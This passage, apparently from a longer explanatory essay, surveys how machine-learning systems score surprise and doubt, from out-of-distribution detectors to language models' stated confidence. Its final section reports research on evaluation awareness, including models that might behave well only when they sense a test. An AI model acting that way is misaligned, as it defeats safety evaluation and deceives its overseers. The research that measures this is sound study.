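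An alarm also has to interrupt somebody. The commander's unease was itself a reason to get out of the house, but a probability does nothing until other software compares it with a threshold and acts. In a small test of detecting hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system, Deußer and colleagues found that Jev ranked attacks above harmless texts almost perfectly (AUROC 0.982), but flagged only half of the attacks when the threshold was 50%.

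These scores also cannot show whether a machine feels anything. When asked about a fair coin, Bongard gives heads a probability of 0.500. Its training rewards that number whether or not a feeling of doubt accompanies it, so the correct answer is not evidence for or against such a feeling.

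## How machines score surprise and doubt

A System One model divides 100% among the answers in the request, whether or not any of them fits the case. To check whether a case fits at all, engineers compute a separate number. Some of these numbers measure surprise, which is how far the case departs from the training examples, and others measure doubt, which is how unsure the model is of its answer. Either kind might rise and fall with a person's unease, and the formulas are short enough to work out which cases would raise each number.

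### Doubt about the answer

The simplest score is high when the model favours no answer strongly:

doubt = 1 − the largest *p*(*k* | *x*)

For a case *x*, the model gives each possible answer *k* a probability *p*(*k* | *x*). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the highest of these probabilities to look for both wrong answers and out-of-distribution inputs. They also warned that this probability alone is a misleading guide to how far to trust an answer.

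One reason is that turning raw scores into probabilities discards information. In Bongard, for example, raw scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same percentages as scores of 2, 1 and 0, because only the differences between scores affect the result. A photo that resembles one known category and a photo that resembles none can therefore get the same top probability.

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, call the lost part "level" (how well the best category matches) and the remaining part "sharpness" (how far that category stands out from the others). They tested both on models that compare images with category names. When the known images showed 200 species of bird, a score based on sharpness accepted 23% of unfamiliar images as birds, compared with 2% for a score based on the highest raw match. On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories,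 sharpness worked better.

### Noise and ignorance

A model can be unsure for two reasons. *JUCAL* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the data, such as wrong labels or overlapping categories. Even someone who knew the true probabilities would have this uncertainty. More examples of the same kind don't reduce it, although measuring additional features might. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about those probabilities, and it should shrink as training data accumulate. For example, a forecast of 50% heads reflects randomness if the coin is ordinary, but ignorance if the coin is bent and nobody has tossed it. A hundred tosses of the bent coin would probably change the forecast.

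Ignorance sounds more like what a doctor feels with an unfamiliar case. To estimate it, researchers train several networks from different random starting points and compare their predictions, a method that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). Where the training examples settle the answer, the networks should agree, and elsewhere they are free to differ. The usual measure of disagreement relies on entropy, *H*, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two answers:

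disagreement = *H*(the networks' average prediction) − the average of each network's own *H*

Suppose two networks both estimate a child's chance of serious infection at 50%. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each network's own prediction. Disagreement is the difference between the two, which is 0, so the formula counts all the doubt as noise. For another child, one network estimates 99% and the other 1%. The average is again 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so disagreement is 0.92 bits. Comparing several answers from one language model applies the same idea.

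These quantities are only estimates, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that they can be very poor. The average entropy is meant to estimate the doubt that would remain after unlimited training, but it comes from networks with limited training. If a fair coin lands heads on its only five tosses, every network may learn to predict heads with near certainty, and the formula will then give low values for both noise and ignorance. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites work that questions whether noise and ignorance can be cleanly separated in large models.

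Disagreement also measures only uncertainty about which of the known answers is right. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks on growing amounts of data and estimated how uncertain its learned settings remained. This uncertainty shrank, as it should, but the classifier became worse at detecting images of anything else. So a system can have nothing left to learn about its own task and still give no warning when it meets something new.

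### Distance from the normal pattern

Other scores compare the case with normal ones, without using the answer. For example, a fire could have two readings, heat and noise, each scaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Hot fires are usually loud, so the readings might have a correlation of 0.9. A fire at (2, 2) is hot and loud, while one at (2, −2) is hot and quiet, like the fire in the house that the fire commander ordered his crew to leave.

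Each reading is two standard deviations from average, and about one normal fire in 22 is at least that far out on a given reading. Checking the readings one at a time can't tell the two fires apart. Nor can adding up the discrepancies, because 2² + 2² is 8 for both. The Mahalanobis distance, *d*, takes the correlation into account:

*d*² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²)

Here *a* and *b* are the readings and *r* is their correlation. For the loud fire, *d*² is (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or 4.2, so *d* is about 2.1. For the quiet fire, *d*² is (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or 80, so *d* is about 8.9. If the readings follow a bell curve, about one normal fire in eight has a larger *d* than the loud fire, and practically none has a *d* as large as the quiet fire's. The quiet fire's *d* is so large because its readings, though each fairly ordinary, are very unusual together.

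This score depends on how the readings fit together, which makes it closer to Klein's account of alarm than to Cowan's. A simple sum of discrepancies would match Cowan's. Somebody still has to choose which readings to record.

With more readings, the formula becomes *d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*), where *z* is the list of readings, *μ* is the list of their averages, and *Σ* is a table of how the readings vary separately and together. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied this formula to an image classifier in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Their readings were the classifier's features, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, and their score was the distance to the nearest category's average. Researchers have since computed similar distances from the internal activity of language models.

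### Errors in rebuilding a case

A system can also learn to summarise normal cases briefly and rebuild them from the summary. Its score is how badly the rebuilt case matches the original:

reconstruction error = ‖*x* − rebuilt *x*‖²

The bars mean squaring the error in each reading and adding up the results. If the system can keep only one number per fire, the best choice here is the average of heat and noise, which it then uses for both readings. The loud fire comes back as (2, 2), with no error. The quiet fire has an average of 0 and comes back as (0, 0), with an error of 8. But a fire at (20, 20) also comes back with no error, although its Mahalanobis distance is about 20.5, because reconstruction error measures only how far a case departs from the usual pattern between heat and noise, not how extreme the readings are.

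*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) combines the two scores in a detector called PRISM. PRISM takes features from several layers of an image network and finds the 512 directions in which normal images vary most. It then multiplies the squared Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the reconstruction error outside them. This would fail for (20, 20) in the fire example, because the reconstruction error is zero and so the product is zero, however large the distance. An error of exactly zero is unlikely with real images.

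Across natural, medical and industrial images, the average AUROC was 0.922 for distance alone, 0.886 for error alone, and 0.935 for their product. For the medical images, error alone did best. The best score therefore depends on how the unfamiliar cases differ from the normal ones, which nobody knows in advance.

### Surprise, and certainty without data

The score for surprise applies the surprisal from the reading-time studies to the probability of a whole case, *p*(*x*):

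surprise = −log *p*(*x*)

For readings that follow a bell curve, surprise equals half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant (using natural logarithms), so the two scores rank cases in the same order. Nobody can write such a formula for photographs, so engineers train a generative model to estimate how probable any image is.

A case can score high on surprise and low on doubt. A classifier that separates two kinds of case using one reading, *x*, might learn that the logarithm of the odds in favour of the first kind (the log-odds) is 3*x*, which makes the probability of that kind 1 / (1 + *e*^(−3*x*)). At *x* = 1, among its training examples, the classifier gives the first kind a probability of 95%. At *x* = 10, where it had no examples, it gives the other kind a probability of about one in ten trillion. A surprise score based on distance from the training examples would be very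 high there, but doubt is almost zero because the formula measures only how far the case lies to one side of the boundary between the two kinds.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in a very common type of network. Each unit in such a network passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. This divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the raw scores follow a straight-line formula. An input that keeps moving outwards in a fixed direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. There, the categories' scores change at different constant rates, so the highest score's lead grows without limit. Under a mild condition, confidence therefore approaches 100% in almost every direction.

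Having the network abstain when its confidence is low doesn't help with unfamiliar inputs, because its confidence on them is high. Hein and colleagues contrast this with networks that score an input by its closeness to stored examples. When an input is far from all the examples, those networks give every category nearly the same probability, which is more like the fire commander's reaction.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover images, because pixel values have a limited range. Still, Hein and colleagues reduced confidence on unrelated images by training networks to assign equal probability to every category when given random noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra category whose probability dominates far from the training data, and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence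 in the original categories.

### Unfamiliar pictures that look probable

Generative models can also have this problem, even though they estimate how probable an image is and don't have to pick a category. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, by giving it photos of house numbers. The average surprise was 3.46 bits per pixel value for new CIFAR-10 photos but only 2.39 for the house numbers. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the house numbers scored about 3,300 bits lower per image on average. Other types of generative model made the same error, and averaging five models did not correct it.

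The explanation is that the house numbers have similar average pixel values to the training data but vary less around them, so they "sit inside" it. Suppose a model learns a bell curve with variance 1 for every pixel value, and unfamiliar images have the same average but a variance of 0.25. Their squared distance from the average is smaller, so each pixel value is on average slightly less surprising, and the differences add up over 3,072 values. The most probable image would be the average one, a flat grey, even though no real photo looks like that. In the experiments, flat images did get the highest likelihoods, and fading the photos towards grey raised their likelihoods.

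Nalisnick and colleagues also derived an approximation for a simplified version of their model. The average log-likelihood of the house numbers minus that of the training photos is about

(12.3*α*₁² + 6.5*α*₂² + 14.5*α*₃²) / 2*σ*²

The figures 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are how much less the house numbers vary in each of the three colour channels. The *α* values depend on what the model has learned, and *σ*² is the variance of the bell curve it uses internally. Every term is a square times a positive number, so further training could change the size of the gap but not its direction. The approximation also explains why the mistake doesn't happen in reverse. A model trained on house numbers correctly gives the more varied photos a lower likelihood.

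Those models are old, but a better model would not necessarily fix the problem. Li and colleagues found that a modern image generator could also fail badly at detecting unfamiliar images. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) gives a more basic reason, that *p*(*x*) for a continuous reading depends on how the reading is expressed. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so no value is unusual. If an engineer records its square instead, the probability density is 5 when the original value was 0.1 and 0.5 when it was 1. The second case now looks ten times less probable than the first, although the quantity itself has not changed.

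### From a score to an action

To turn scores into alarms, benchmark researchers usually set a threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of known cases (a specificity of 95%), then count the unfamiliar cases it misses. This threshold would produce too many false alarms for many practical uses. The detector would still flag 5% of known cases, and these would make up nearly all the alarms when unfamiliar cases are rare.

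When a system can abstain and pass the case to a person, the threshold for answering can depend on how bad a wrong answer is compared with asking. Suppose a wrong answer is ten times as bad as asking. If the top answer has probability *p*, answering has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − *p*) and asking has a loss of 1, so the system should answer only when *p* is above 90%. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated. At *x* = 10, the classifier with log-odds of 3*x* would be far above the threshold and would answer, whether or not its confidence was justified.

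Conformal prediction does not need calibrated probabilities. According to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s. Instead of one answer it returns a set of answers, by a procedure that *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) sets out:

1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits a case, such as 1 minus the answer's probability.
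2. Compute this score for the correct answer in each of a number of fresh cases, and find a cutoff that most of the scores do not exceed.
3. For a new case, return every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

With 99 fresh cases and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.7, an answer needs a probability of at least 30% to be included in the set. Suppose a model diagnosing a child gives 60% to a virus, 35% to pneumonia and 5% to anything else. The set then contains the virus and pneumonia. If the model gives 97% to a virus, the set contains only the virus. If it gives four diagnoses 25% each, the set is empty, which may mean that none of them fits.

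The guarantee is

P(the correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − *α*

where *α* is the error rate the user accepts, here 10%. To see why it holds, rank the new case's score for its correct answer among the other 99. If it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and then the set includes the correct answer. The model can be poor, in which case the sets become large.

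The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. This assumption is weaker than independence, but it fails if the new child comes from a hospital with different patients or has a disease that none of the fresh cases had. The guarantee therefore does not hold in the situations where a sense of alarm would be most useful.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If 950 of 1,000 children are well and 50 are seriously ill, a method could include the right answer for every well child and none of the ill ones, and still exceed its 90% target. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that, without assumptions about the data, a method could guarantee 90% for each individual case only by returning every possible answer, which would make it useless. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free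 Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Vovk, Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman with earlier proofs of this kind.

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers for each case, to let a classifier abstain. One simple rule is to answer only when the set contains a single answer, but those answers can be wrong more often than the target error rate. Suppose there are 1,000 cases with two possible answers each, and the set contains both answers in 500 cases and one answer in the other 500. The sets with both answers can't be wrong, so if the sets miss the correct answer in 100 cases overall, 20% of the single answers are wrong.

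The same ranking argument can limit false alarms. If a detector flags only cases that score above the 95th-lowest of 99 normal ones, it will flag a new normal case at most 5% of the time, again assuming exchangeability. This doesn't limit how many bad cases it misses, because the calculation involves only normal ones.

### Subtle and obvious novelty

How many unfamiliar cases detectors miss depends heavily on how unfamiliar those cases are. For *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), the researchers photographed more than 3.1 million objects of 444 kinds as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. They trained networks to recognise certain foods, such as almonds or varieties of wheat, and tested 22 detectors on everything else.

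The best detector, GRAM, checks whether features inside the network occur together in their usual combinations, much like the fire example. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the known foods, it missed 36% of other foods and 20% of non-food objects, such as glass and stones, but none of the unrelated photos from other collections. The researchers argue that throwing away 5% of good food is usually unacceptable. When they set the threshold to accept 99% of the known foods, GRAM missed 55% of other foods and 37% of non-food objects. Judged only by its AUROC of 0.94 for non-food objects, GRAM would seem much more dependable.

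Some of GRAM's mistakes are ones a person might make, such as passing 79% of blanched peanuts in one network trained on almonds. But it also passed 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts, which people can easily tell from almonds. So even a detector that responds to combinations of features doesn't necessarily flag the same things a person would.

The later PRISM study tested 23 detectors on a wider range of images. For a standard network trained on ImageNet, these are the shares of unfamiliar images that five scores missed at the 95% setting:

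| Score | New kinds of object | Textures | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 76.2% | 70.5% | 78.0% |
| Energy | 94.6% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 70.1% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Reconstruction error | 83.0% | 23.9% | 0.0% |
| PRISM | 70.3% | 9.4% | 0.0% |

Photos of new kinds of object are the subtle test because they look much like ImageNet photos. PRISM greatly improves on plain Mahalanobis distance for textures, but not for new objects. Obvious departures are not always easier for a machine to detect than subtle ones. Energy, a method that combines the raw scores of all the categories and treats a high total as normal, had an AUROC of 0.16 for handwritten digits, so it usually rated a digit as more normal than an ImageNet photo. With a different network design, its AUROC was 0.77.

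Part of the difficulty comes from the tests. In another set of supposedly unfamiliar images, Krumpl and colleagues found a cruise liner that PRISM had matched to ImageNet's "ocean liner" and black olives on a pizza that it had matched to "pizza". Both count as misses, although the matches were reasonable. The new objects in the table come from a collection that other researchers checked more carefully for such overlaps, so labelling mistakes probably explain less of the failure there.

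Detectors that use both images and language have a similar weakness. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that its method missed 61% of the new objects and 18% of the textures. De la Jara and colleagues compared seven detectors on 17 collections of known images and found that the best one varied by collection. Every detector missed more than 80% of unfamiliar images in at least one collection. The team's remedy converts the original score, the level and the sharpness to percentiles among known images, then uses the lowest of the three, so one low percentile is enough to flag an image. This cut the average miss rate of one widely used detector from 42.6% to 30.5%.

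### Unusual and wrong

Li and colleagues think better formulas will not solve the problem, because the scores measure the wrong thing. Doubt scores measure how uncertain the model's choice among known labels is, and distance scores measure how unusual the model's features are. Neither measures whether the case comes from a different source than the training data. A classifier that separates cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the aeroplane has a feature that the classifier uses to tell them apart.

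When a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs, Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for them overlapped. In tests of 14 ImageNet networks, scores based on the model's confidence missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. The opposite mistake also occurred with photos that showed several known objects. The models' confidence was low on these photos, although such photos were common in the training data.

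To find out how much better a detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the features of known images from those of unfamiliar ones, which a real detector would not have during training. Even this classifier made mistakes, so the features lacked some of the necessary information. Irrelevant features caused much of the remaining error. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points, but the features that helped detect one kind of novelty worsened detection of other kinds.

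Larger models trained on more data do better, though the largest one in the study still lacked some of the information it needed. Training a model to be unsure about examples of unfamiliar images improved detection in most tests, but accuracy fell by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images, where the model should still have worked. Adding a separate category for "anything else" helped only when the new cases resembled the examples in that category.

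Surprise has the same difficulty. Suppose that readings from a normal machine follow a bell curve centered on 0, and readings from a faulty machine follow one centered on 2, both with variance 1. A reading of −3 is more surprising than a reading of 2. But a reading of 2 is about seven times more likely to come from the faulty machine than from the normal one, while a reading of −3 is about 3,000 times more likely to come from the normal one. An engineer needs to know something about faults as well as normal readings to tell which readings indicate a fault.

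The argument is strongest for detectors that must handle any kind of novelty without examples. On an almond sorting line, a good measure of novelty would be enough, because anything that isn't an almond is unwanted, so "unusual" and "wrong" mean nearly the same thing. In a family doctor's surgery the two often differ, so even a perfect measure of novelty would miss some ill children and flag some healthy ones.

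## Alarm signals inside language models

The scores described so far come mostly from classifiers, which cannot comment on their own answers. With a language model, researchers can ask how sure it is and also look at its internal activity while it answers. If the activity separates good answers from bad ones but the model's stated confidence does not, the model somewhat resembles the neonatal nurses who could pick out sick babies before they could describe how.

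### Confidence in words

The simplest test is to have a model answer questions and state how likely each answer is to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Newer models have since overtaken those 15. Some questions required calculation or picturing moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, which a model can only guess.

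The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than this guesser.

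Gemini and the volunteer had the two best Brier scores, which were nearly equal, but the Brier score also rewards correct answers. Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 in the same way. Varying the stated confidence from question to question removed about half of the volunteer's error but only 28% of Gemini's. On these figures, the volunteer had the better sense of which answers to doubt, though one person is too few for a firm comparison.

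Models can be far more overconfident about problems that nobody has solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's probabilities for these averaged 61.7%, so it should have solved about 54, but it solved nine (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs.

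The model's probabilities were better for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714, than for estimating its chance of solving them. It solved three of the eight problems to which it had given 80–89%, and two of the 42 to which it had given 50–59%. A mathematician could use these probabilities to decide where to start, but not to predict success. Even the ranking is uncertain, because there were only nine successes and some were linked. One argument settled two problems and another settled three. When the model was confident but failed, it had often reduced the problem to a simpler-looking one and treated the reduction as nearly a proof. People make a similar mistake when they feel sure because their information is consistent.

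A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, to reward this. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining carries no penalty. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined, or only partly answered, about 9%. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time.

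Gemini 4 Carbon did this only 4% of the time. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate does not prove good judgment. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

### Where the stated number comes from

A sceptic can say that none of this measures doubt. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that stated confidence is just more generated text. On this view, a model learns how people talk when they feel sure, which may not match how often those people are right.

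Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether a language model forms an estimate of its confidence before it is asked for one. They had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answer trivia questions and then state its confidence. If the model made up a figure only on request, its activity before the request should contain nothing specific to confidence. The researchers recorded the activity at the line break just after a low-confidence answer and inserted it at the same place after a high-confidence answer to another question. The stated confidence fell, even though the second question and its answer were unchanged. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between two answers of equal confidence caused some disturbance, but no such shift in either direction.

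A language model processes text in order, so Gemma processed the line break before it reached the request for a confidence rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma automatically forms an estimate along with the answer, stores it, and reads it out later. Like the alarm felt by the nurse who had not set out to check the baby, this estimate seems to arise unprompted. But in these experiments it showed up only when the prompt asked for it, so it did not interrupt anything.

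The stored estimate also explained differences in stated confidence that the answer's word probabilities did not. This matters because a separate evaluation could reveal that the answer is wrong, which a signal that merely repeats what produced the answer can't do. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses a looser standard, counting any internal signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones as self-monitoring, whether or not a separate system produces it. Gemma's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.71, meets that standard.

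These results count against the strong sceptical claim that the number has no basis in the model's processing of the answer, but they don't show that the number is accurate. After the researchers scrambled the answer, restoring the activity at the line break recovered only part of the original confidence, so other processes probably contribute.

### Familiar names and invented answers

One source of misplaced confidence is a signal that a name is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found patterns in a model's activity that indicated whether it could recall facts about a person or thing. Strengthening the pattern for unknown names made the model refuse to answer questions about known ones, while strengthening the pattern for known names made it invent facts about unknown ones.

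*If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (Naru News, 2026) describes a related mechanism that Anthropic later found in one of its own models. A circuit that produces "I don't know" is on by default, and a signal that the model recognizes a name switches it off. When the name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact, the signal can still switch the circuit off, and the model then makes up something plausible.

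The model goes wrong because the signal registers only that a name is familiar, while answering the question requires knowing a fact about whoever or whatever is named. People can make much the same mistake. A faint vibration led them to call test items familiar that they had never seen. In both cases, a sense of familiarity arises without the knowledge that normally comes with it.

Language models may internally represent whether a question can be answered, even while they invent an answer to one that can't. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2023 that found signs of this. Training may discourage models from responding that a question can't be answered. Naru News cites a research paper that classed nine of ten widely used AI tests as giving no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing.

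### Asking the same question ten times

Naru News also gives the example of an AI system asked three times for a person's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. The disagreement between the answers shows that the system was guessing, although any one of them would have looked confident on its own.

Semantic entropy turns this into a score. It resembles the disagreement between several networks, but uses repeated answers from one model, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Differences in wording alone should not count. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the example of "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think". A second model therefore compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The score, as *HalluScan*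 (2026) sets it out, is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of the answers in group *k*, and Σ means adding up over the groups. Suppose ten answers fall into three meanings, with six, three and one answers. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23. They add up to 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural ones. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats, the most possible.

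Longer texts need an adapted method, because two essays can agree on one point and differ on another. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores one claim at a time. It sorts 25 other outputs by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy across the three groups.

Ten identical answers give a score of 0 whether they are right or wrong. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) had Llama 3 8B answer questions from a standard reading test ten times each. For about 12% of the invented answers, all ten outputs were identical. To address this, the paper trains the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain.

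Answers can also differ in wording but share the same wrong meaning. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports this in 39% of the cases with invented answers on a set of ambiguous questions, and in 99% on a set of financial summaries. Word probabilities helped identify some of these cases, because on six of seven datasets the model typically gave its words lower probabilities than when it was right. But between 21% and 56% of the cases still had higher word probabilities than the typical correct answer. Neither score is reliable when a model fluently makes the same mistake every time.

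### Words that a model has but cannot produce

A model that consistently gives a wrong answer may still be able to identify the right one. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-72B for the word for the belief that countries should run their foreign relations without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, which would give a semantic entropy of 0. The model picked the intended word, "unilateralism", from four options in every order they tried. It also produced the word in all 20 attempts when told that it began with *u*.

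People have a similar experience when a word is on the tip of the tongue and they know it but cannot produce it. Xia and colleagues tested six open models for this pattern, using 2,406 definitions in English and Chinese. Depending on the model, the models failed to produce 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones in 21 attempts. They clearly recognised about 11 of the missed English words for every one they clearly did not. Giving them the correct first letter raised success in English by 50 percentage points compared with another round of attempts without it, and a wrong letter lowered success.

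Models recognized some of the words by inferring them from the definition. When the researchers replaced the right word with a plausible decoy, models chose the decoy 28–41% of the time. The first-letter test is stronger evidence because it offers no options, but a model could still work the word out from the letter and the definition instead of recalling it.

A person with a word on the tip of the tongue usually knows that they would recognise it. But the models' reports of this state did not predict which missing words they could recognise, and their stated confidence distinguished failed attempts from successful ones no better than chance. Several quantities that the researchers computed from the models did distinguish them, and two of these were available before the models produced any output.

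This is a fairly close parallel to tacit knowledge, because the system contains information about a coming failure but does not report it. The parallel is incomplete, though, because the computed quantities could not reliably distinguish a word the model had but failed to retrieve from one it did not have. Also, the fact that researchers can compute a warning does not show that the model uses it.

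Xia and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the finding that Gemma's stated confidence draws on an internal estimate. But the studies used different models and tasks, and such estimates may work better for trivia questions than for missing words. For now, it seems safest to assume that a model's stated confidence reflects its internal state on some tasks but not others.

### Suspicion that a situation is a test

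People can also sense that a situation is staged. Researchers call a language model's ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass a safety test and then behave badly in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model had harmful aims. The model had written so often about being in a test that the evaluator thought the results were unreliable.

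Their own study, from August 2026, separates what a model represents from what it writes. For each of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the researchers built a probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from a network's internal activity. They used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers took the average difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt as a direction and scored any new prompt by how far its activity lay along it.

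The researchers then tested whether the probe could distinguish real users' requests from questions in an honesty test. A network processes its input in successive layers, and they tried the probe at each one. At the best layer, its AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models.

The models rarely wrote anything about this. The researchers had each model answer 1,000 questions from the honesty test three times, and had GPT-5.4 rate each output for signs of awareness, from 0 (none) to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs got a 0. The probe's score also predicted the ratings only weakly, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model and at every layer.

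That figure may understate the link, because signs of awareness were so rare. If 5% of outputs contain one, even a probe that ranked all of them at the top would have a correlation of only about 0.38. Random directions in the activity are a fairer comparison. They did about as well as the probe, and in four of the six models they reached a higher peak correlation. So the internal distinction did not predict which outputs would mention a test, but it can still influence what models write. When the researchers artificially strengthened the test side of the distinction, the average rating rose by roughly 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. Leading models may mention tests more readily without this intervention, since at least one did so often enough to deter an evaluator.

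*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a June 2026 study by Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, found similarly loose relationships between measures of awareness across 37 open models. It measured how well models distinguish tests from real use, how much the description of a situation changes their behaviour, and how well probes can detect the distinction between tests and real use. If awareness were a single ability, models that scored high on one measure should tend to score high on the others. Only one of the 15 correlations between measures was statistically significant, and it was strongly negative (−0.79). Models that were better at spotting tests tended to have safety behaviour that was less resistant to changes in framing.

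On average, 35 models complied with 18.0% of a set of harmful requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real, so the models didn't simply behave better under observation.

Nayan and colleagues asked 37 models directly whether a conversation was a test, and 24 did better than chance. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training models to follow instructions improved their performance more than increasing their size did.

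### Reading the layout

Tests often have numbered options and rigid templates, while real requests are chatty, so a probe or a model could tell them apart by layout alone. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) checks this by varying layout and purpose independently, presenting both tests and real requests in test-like and chat-like layouts. According to Nayan and colleagues' summary of the findings, probes trained in the usual way mainly tracked layout, but training on prompts that balanced the two recovered a genuine signal of purpose.

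The models' own judgments also became less accurate. When Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts of the four kinds, the best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's score dropped from 0.676 on ordinary conversations to 0.508, close to guessing. It classified nearly all prompts that looked like tests as tests, whether they were tests or real requests.

This objection applies more to the evaluation of Heidari and colleagues' probe than to its training. The paired training prompts differed mainly in whom the model was supposedly talking to, but the evaluation used questions from an honesty test and messages from real users, which differ in many ways besides their purpose.

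A distinction that a model represents but rarely mentions may not be tacit knowledge, because Shanks and St. John's objections to the letter-string experiments apply here too. Many of these models can partly tell tests from real use when asked, so they can report some of what they rarely volunteer. And if a network has learned to recognize only layout, asking it about tests is like asking someone who has learned pairs of letters about the rules of a grammar.

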